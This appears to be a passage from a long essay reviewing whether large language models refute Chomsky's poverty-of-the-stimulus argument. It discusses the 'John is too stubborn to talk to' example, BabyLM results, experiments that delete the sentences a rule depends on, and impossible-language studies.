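In his 2022 paper, Sejnowski takes a different view of moral behaviour, treating it as something a system can learn. He compares fine-tuning with the feedback children get from parents and society about good and bad behaviour, and says LLMs need the same guidance. This does not show that an LLM trained this way would reason from principles, which "The False Promise of ChatGPT" demanded.

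Sejnowski's mirror hypothesis does not fit the Mars conversation well. Watumull ended by asking whether ChatGPT's moral indifference was immoral. ChatGPT rejected the premise and answered that having no moral beliefs did not necessarily make it indifferent.

### "John is too stubborn to talk to"

The essay's only detailed grammatical example is "John is too stubborn to talk to", which means that John is so stubborn that other people cannot usefully talk to him. If you add "Bill" to the end, John becomes the person who would do the talking.

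The phrase "to talk to" doesn't specify who talks or who is addressed. In "John is too stubborn to talk to", John is the person addressed, and the talker is people in general. Adding "Bill" to the end makes Bill the person addressed and John the talker. Chomsky and colleagues suggest that a machine would misread the shorter sentence by analogy with "John ate an apple" and "John ate". Since "John ate" means that John ate something or other, the machine would take the shorter sentence to mean that John won't talk to someone or other.

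The gap also follows structural rules. It can be inside a further clause, as in "John is too stubborn to expect anyone to talk to", where John is still the person nobody talks to. But it cannot be inside a relative clause, so "John is too stubborn to visit anyone who talked to" is gibberish, although adding "Bill" at the end repairs it. Questions have a similar restriction, so linguists see one general principle behind both patterns, and hardly any parent explains it to a child.

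Chomsky and colleagues wrote only that a program "may well" misread the sentence. They printed the Mars conversation at length but reported no test of the grammar. The prediction had some basis, since ChatGPT failed on at least one similar sentence that month. When asked about "Sam is too sick to talk to", it said it was unclear who was talking to whom.

The reasoning in "The False Promise of ChatGPT" is weaker than the example. The essay says LLMs may misread the sentence because they "cannot explain the rules of English syntax", but most English speakers cannot explain those rules either, and they still understand the sentence. The essay itself says that linguists work out consciously and laboriously what a child builds by instinct.

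Some models can now do part of a linguist's job as well. In *Large Linguistic Models* (2025), Gašper Beguš, Maksymilian Dąbkowski and Ryan Rhodes asked several LLMs to draw tree diagrams showing how the phrases in a sentence fit inside one another, including sentences with clauses nested inside clauses. They also made up 30 miniature languages of 40 words each and asked the models to find the rules governing their sounds. OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that works through a problem step by step before answering, did far better than the others. The invented languages matter most because o1 could not have memorised an analysis of them.

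So the flat claim that LLMs cannot explain grammatical rules has not held up. The result is less relevant to children, who learn grammar without being able to draw a syntax tree, whereas an LLM's training text probably includes plenty of linguistics. Sejnowski does not discuss the "stubborn" sentence in his slides or in the parts of his email that Marcus quotes.

### Languages no child could learn

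Chomsky makes a stronger case in *ChatGPT and human intelligence* (Chomsky and Mirfakhraie, 2023), an email interview from that April. He says LLMs have a minor flaw and a major one as accounts of how children learn language.

The minor flaw is the amount of data. Chomsky cites experiments by Stephen Crain, Lila Gleitman and others as evidence that very young children know far more about their language than they show in speech. He adds that Charles Yang's statistical studies found that children have very sparse evidence to learn from. One reason is Zipf's law, under which a few words occur constantly and most hardly ever. A child may know thousands of words but rarely or never hear most of their possible combinations.

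Bever and colleagues add that hierarchical categories play a role in child language from the start, as do constraints on what pronouns can refer to. For example, "he" can refer to John in "John thinks he is tired" but not in "He thinks John is tired". If children respect such constraints almost as soon as they start combining words, they have had little time to learn them by gathering statistics. Bever and colleagues also point out that language builds an infinite number of combinations out of discrete elements, and they appeal to a principle of maximum computational simplicity in nature.

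Chomsky says the major flaw of LLMs is that they do just as well with impossible languages, which children could not learn in the normal way. One example would be a language that formed every question by reversing the order of the words. He compares an LLM to a physicist whose theory lists things that happen and things that cannot happen but makes no distinction between them. In an email to Marcus, he argued that any improvement on real languages would come with an improvement on impossible ones, so better models would only make the flaw clearer.

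The reasoning is good if LLMs learn the kinds of rules that human languages lack as easily as the kinds they have. A theory of how children learn should explain why human languages have some kinds and not others, and a system that learned both equally easily would not explain that. But neither the essay nor the interview cites an experiment showing that LLMs learn both equally well. Chomsky infers this from their design.

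Even if Chomsky is right that language models can also learn impossible languages, the objection does not save the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, because a learner that mastered English and a hundred impossible languages would still have mastered English. The amount of training data, which Chomsky calls the minor flaw, matters more to that argument.

Sejnowski does not discuss impossible languages in his email, as Marcus quotes it, or in his slides. He could say that the brain's evolved biases make some languages easier for people to learn than others, but he would then have to explain which biases rule out a language that reverses its questions, and why those biases are not specific to language.

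## Do language models refute the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument?

They refute one version of it. Today's LLMs have learned the main-clause question rule, and harder rules, without anyone writing a grammar into them. But the argument is about children, and no model has yet learned these rules reliably from the amount of language a child hears.

In 2022 Alex Warstadt and Samuel Bowman worked out when a model's success would count against nativism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and (Large) Language Models*, a supplement to Dupre's entry, explains their two main conditions. The model must not have an advantage children lack, such as far more text, and it must not start with a built-in bias towards the grammar it learns. Even then, success would show only that the grammar can be learned, not that children learn it that way.

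### The data gap

Children hear about 2 to 7 million words a year, which makes 10 to 35 million by the age of five. Recent LLMs train on tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). With 10 trillion as a low figure for the LLM, the ratio is between

10^13 / (3.5 × 10^7) ≈ 290,000

and

10^13 / 10^7 = 1,000,000

A child would need at least 1.4 million years to hear that much. (The true gap is a little smaller, because many tokens are only parts of words.)

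How much this matters depends on what the nativist is claiming. In 2015 Martin Everaert, Chomsky and colleagues claimed that statistical methods could never tell "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" from the ungrammatical "How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?" unless someone built in the right formal structures. *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2025) cites this as one of several such predictions. The prediction now looks wrong. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from four classic cases, including the yes/no question and several kinds of forbidden "who" and "what" question. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored above 90 percent in all nine of the test's categories. That is strong evidence that text can be enough to learn these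 distinctions, but it doesn't tell us whether 35 million words would be enough.

### Models with a child's ration of words

Since 2023, researchers have competed in the BabyLM challenge to train the best model on 10 million or 100 million words. The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The two sentences in each pair differ slightly, and only one is grammatical. The model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Guessing would score 50 percent, and individual people score close to 90 percent.

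*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviewed the best results from the first three rounds and related studies. The top model, GPT-BERT, scored 81 percent with 10 million words of training text and 86 percent with 100 million. These scores are impressive, but the comparison with children favors the model. Only about 10 percent of its training text was speech to children. Entrants could also train on the same text several times, and under the current limit of ten passes, a model given 100 million words can process a billion in total. A plain GPT-2, which only predicts the next word, scored 75 percent with 100 million words. The 2026 round added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. According to *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), its tests also compare models with people's reading times and with the ages at which children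 learn words.

Most of BLiMP covers ordinary grammar, which nativists never said was hard to learn from speech. Yang and colleagues tested the disputed cases. They trained GPT-2-style networks on 10 to 100 million words. In the sets of up to 50 million words, about three-quarters of the text was transcribed speech. They compared pairs such as "Will the man who did read the book leave?" and "Did the man who read the book will leave?"

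The networks did badly on these questions. They chose the right one 56 percent of the time after training on 10 million words, 54 percent after 50 million, and 52 percent after 100 million, which is no better than chance. Yang and colleagues treat the 56 percent as a sign that the network has picked up some structure. I doubt it, because a crude model that uses only the previous four words scored 61 percent on the same pairs after the same training.

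Children's errors look different from the networks'. In Crain and Nakayama's experiment, the younger children produced only 38 percent of the questions correctly and the older ones 80 percent, but none of them made the mistake of moving the first "is". The networks preferred that mistake almost half the time. The kinds of error can be compared even though the percentages can't, since producing a question is harder than choosing between two. The original GPT-2, whose training text would take a child about 730 years to hear, reached 79 percent.

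The networks did better on the forbidden "who" and "what" questions, scoring 68 percent at 10 million words and 72 percent at 50 million. The four-word model scored 58 and 61 percent, so here the networks had probably learned something about structure.

### Taking the deciding sentences away

Warstadt and Bowman recommend a more direct experiment. If nativists say that a learner needs a certain kind of sentence to learn a rule, researchers can delete every such sentence from the training text and see whether a model learns the rule anyway.

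*Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (Misra and Mahowald, 2024) did this with phrases like "a beautiful five days", which are odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. Models trained on a modest amount of text learned the pattern without any examples of it, by generalising from related, more common phrases such as "a few days". Kabir Ahuja and colleagues (2025) removed from the training text every sentence in which other words separated the subject from its verb. Their models still ranked "The key to the cabinets is on the table" above the version with "are", though both were consistent with the remaining text.

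These results support the earlier suggestion that learners can infer a rule without hearing the sentences that linguists count. But neither pattern is as hard to learn as the yes/no question. With 10 million words, the networks scored 56 percent when Yang and colleagues deleted the deciding questions and 55 percent when they put them back at their natural rate. The questions made almost no difference, but the networks had hardly learned the rule in either case.

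### Questions with two gaps

"Who" and "what" questions leave a gap later in the sentence, as after "with" in "I know who you talked with yesterday". Ethan Wilcox, Richard Futrell and Roger Levy argued that networks learn to link the question word to the gap and learn where gaps cannot go, and that children would therefore need no inborn help to learn either.

Lan and colleagues replied with sentences in which the first gap is allowed only because there is a second. "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon" is grammatical, if awkward, and means that John's talking to a certain person will soon annoy that person. Adding "you" after "annoy" fills the second gap and makes the sentence ungrammatical. The same happens with "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy soon".

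Lan and colleagues tested seven models on thousands of such pairs, counting any preference for the grammatical version as a success. GPT-3 did best, with 41 percent on the first type and 72 percent on the second. None of the others scored above 18 percent on the first or 30 percent on the second. Their scores are far below chance, which suggests that these networks predicted an object after a verb like "annoy". The researchers therefore added an easier test of whether a network treats a gap as more likely when "who" appears earlier in the sentence than when "that" does. Only GPT-3 and GPT-j, another very large model, did convincingly well.

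A failure like this could come from the network or from the text it learned from. To test this, Lan and colleagues took one network trained on Wikipedia text, equivalent to about eight years of language for a child, and retrained it with 200 artificial examples added to that text. On the gentler test, its score rose from 14 to 66 percent for the first type and from 57 to 97 percent for the second. On the stricter test, it rose only from 1 to 5 percent and from 14 to 36 percent. They tentatively conclude from this single training run that the original text was too poor.

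The retraining also gives the other side some support. At an average of 27 tokens per sentence, the Wikipedia text has about 3.3 million sentences, so the additions made up roughly 0.006 percent of it. That is a fifth of the rate at which the child Nina heard deciding questions, a rate Legate and Yang thought too low. The added sentences resembled the test sentences, which must have helped, but evidently a very small number of examples can have a large effect.

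### Do networks prefer rules about phrases?

Warstadt and Bowman's second condition concerns what is built into a network before training. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, trained networks to turn statements into questions, using only examples that fitted both the main-clause rule and a rule based on word order. They then tested which rule each network had adopted, and repeated the experiment with a verb-tense task. Many design details affected the outcome, but only networks with built-in tree structures favoured the phrase-based rule on both tasks.

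At the time, this seemed to support nativism. Ahuja and colleagues have since trained networks on the same examples to predict the next word instead of converting one sentence into another, and these networks did adopt the phrase-based rule. So a network's training goal can produce a preference that had seemed to need special architecture. But the result did not carry over to real speech in *How poor is the stimulus?*, where networks trained to predict words in speech to children still favoured word order.

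If children learn language more efficiently than networks because they have an inborn preference for phrases, building that preference into networks should close the gap. Yang and colleagues tried this with networks trained on 10 million words. One network's attention followed the grammatical links between words, another was trained on nested brackets before any English, and a third began with a short memory that lengthened during training, as a child's does. The first improved on yes/no questions and on words like "herself", but not on the forbidden "who" and "what" questions, where a combination of the other two helped. None of the changes made the networks as efficient as children in every area. This is some evidence that grammatical structure helps a learner, but also that networks lack something else.

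### Impossible languages

Chomsky's other objection was that LLMs learn real languages no more easily than languages no child could learn. *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training GPT-2 from scratch on altered versions of English. Some versions reversed or shuffled the words, and others put a verb's marker a fixed number of words after the verb. GPT-2 learned ordinary English better than every altered version.

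Tim Hunter objected in 2025 that the experiment never compared a counting rule with a rule based on phrases, which is the contrast linguists care about. In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025), Bowers and Mitchell argued that GPT-2 had learned several of the altered languages almost as easily as English, and that this alone rules such models out as theories of human learning. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) extended the method to other languages and found no stable boundary between possible and impossible languages. Models often did better on the impossible version.

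Results from 2026 are mixed too. Wang and Ma (2026) found in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* that GPT-2 had much more trouble with reversed English than with normal English, while the LSTM, an older type of network, showed little difference. They trained each model only once per language. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured perplexity in *Scaling Makes It Possible*. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. GPT-2's perplexity was 21.0 on the normal text and 21.2 on the reversed text, a gap of 1 percent. With the displaced verb marker, the gap was about 33 percent for GPT-2 but only 1 percent for Qwen2.5, a model with 14 billion weights.

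A scrambling that can be undone preserves all the information in a sentence, so a perfect predictor would predict the scrambled and original versions equally well. Any gap in performance between the two therefore reflects the learner's own biases. Random shuffling destroys information that no learner can recover, and there the gap grew slightly with the size of the model. However, the larger models had already learned ordinary language before Jia and colleagues trained them on the altered versions, so they may have learned to decode scrambled English rather than to acquire an impossible language from scratch.

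Chomsky was wrong about GPT-2 if he meant that it has no preferences, but its preferences only loosely match the limits of human language. It is also unclear how firm those limits are in people. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, point to a 2003 experiment in which people learned an impossible variant of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language. Supporters of the distinction between possible and impossible languages reply that the two engage different parts of the brain.

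Both camps face a dilemma here. If LLMs favour human-like languages, they resemble human learners more, but they may also have the sort of bias that Warstadt and Bowman's second condition excludes. If they have no such preference, as Chomsky says, they are poor models of a child but stronger evidence against the claim that grammar cannot be learned without such a preference. To resolve the dilemma, Chomsky's critics would have to show that the bias is not specific to language. Futrell and Mahowald suggest a preference for patterns that link nearby words, which would be useful for many other tasks.

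### Where linguists now stand

Steven Piantadosi takes the most radical position, arguing that LLMs make so few grammatical errors that they are the best theory of language available, and that their success undermines Chomsky's whole approach, including inborn grammar. His conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Bazin and colleagues conclude that the child-sized models neither refute the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument nor show that universal grammar is necessary.

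Lan and colleagues, including Roni Katzir, who published a reply to Piantadosi in 2023, discuss the error "The keys to the cabinet is", where the verb should be "are". People make this mistake when they are distracted or hurried, and less often when they have time. A network doesn't get distracted or hurried, so if it gives "is" the higher probability, the error reflects what it has learned. Dupre raises a more general doubt. Text reflects speakers' beliefs, aims and habits as well as their grammar, and the most compact summary of all this need not contain the grammar that people know. If so, a model could write perfect English and we could still learn little from it about people's linguistic competence.

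That worry is reasonable, and researchers can now investigate it by looking for grammatical information inside a network, altering it and seeing whether the output changes as expected. Futrell and Mahowald say that such experiments have found hierarchical structure in LLMs, though it does not always generalise as it would in people.

Futrell and Mahowald take a middle position. They think linguistic theory still gives the best account of what speakers know, and that researchers need its concepts to understand LLMs. But they reject the old assumption that a learner must choose from a narrow range of grammars. As a network grows, its errors on new data first fall, then rise as it starts to memorise, and then often fall again. Very large networks tend towards simple solutions despite their flexibility. Inborn biases might likewise be soft preferences instead of fixed limits, and they allow that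 some could be specific to language.

Sejnowski comes closest to this view, but he denies that any of the inborn biases are specific to grammar. The experiments have not settled that question. Futrell and Mahowald remark that a connectionist from the 1980s could fairly look at today's models and say "see, I knew it could work!" Sejnowski was one of those connectionists, and GPT-5.4's performance and the experiments with deleted sentences support him on that point.

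The child-sized models are harder for him to explain. He could answer that they lack a child's senses and growing brain, and research on word learning gives this some support. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) trained a network on about a year and a half of recordings from a camera mounted on one child. It matched words to new pictures about as well as a leading image classifier trained on far more data. But nobody has yet shown that the same kind of experience teaches grammar, and blind children learn to talk without seeing anything.
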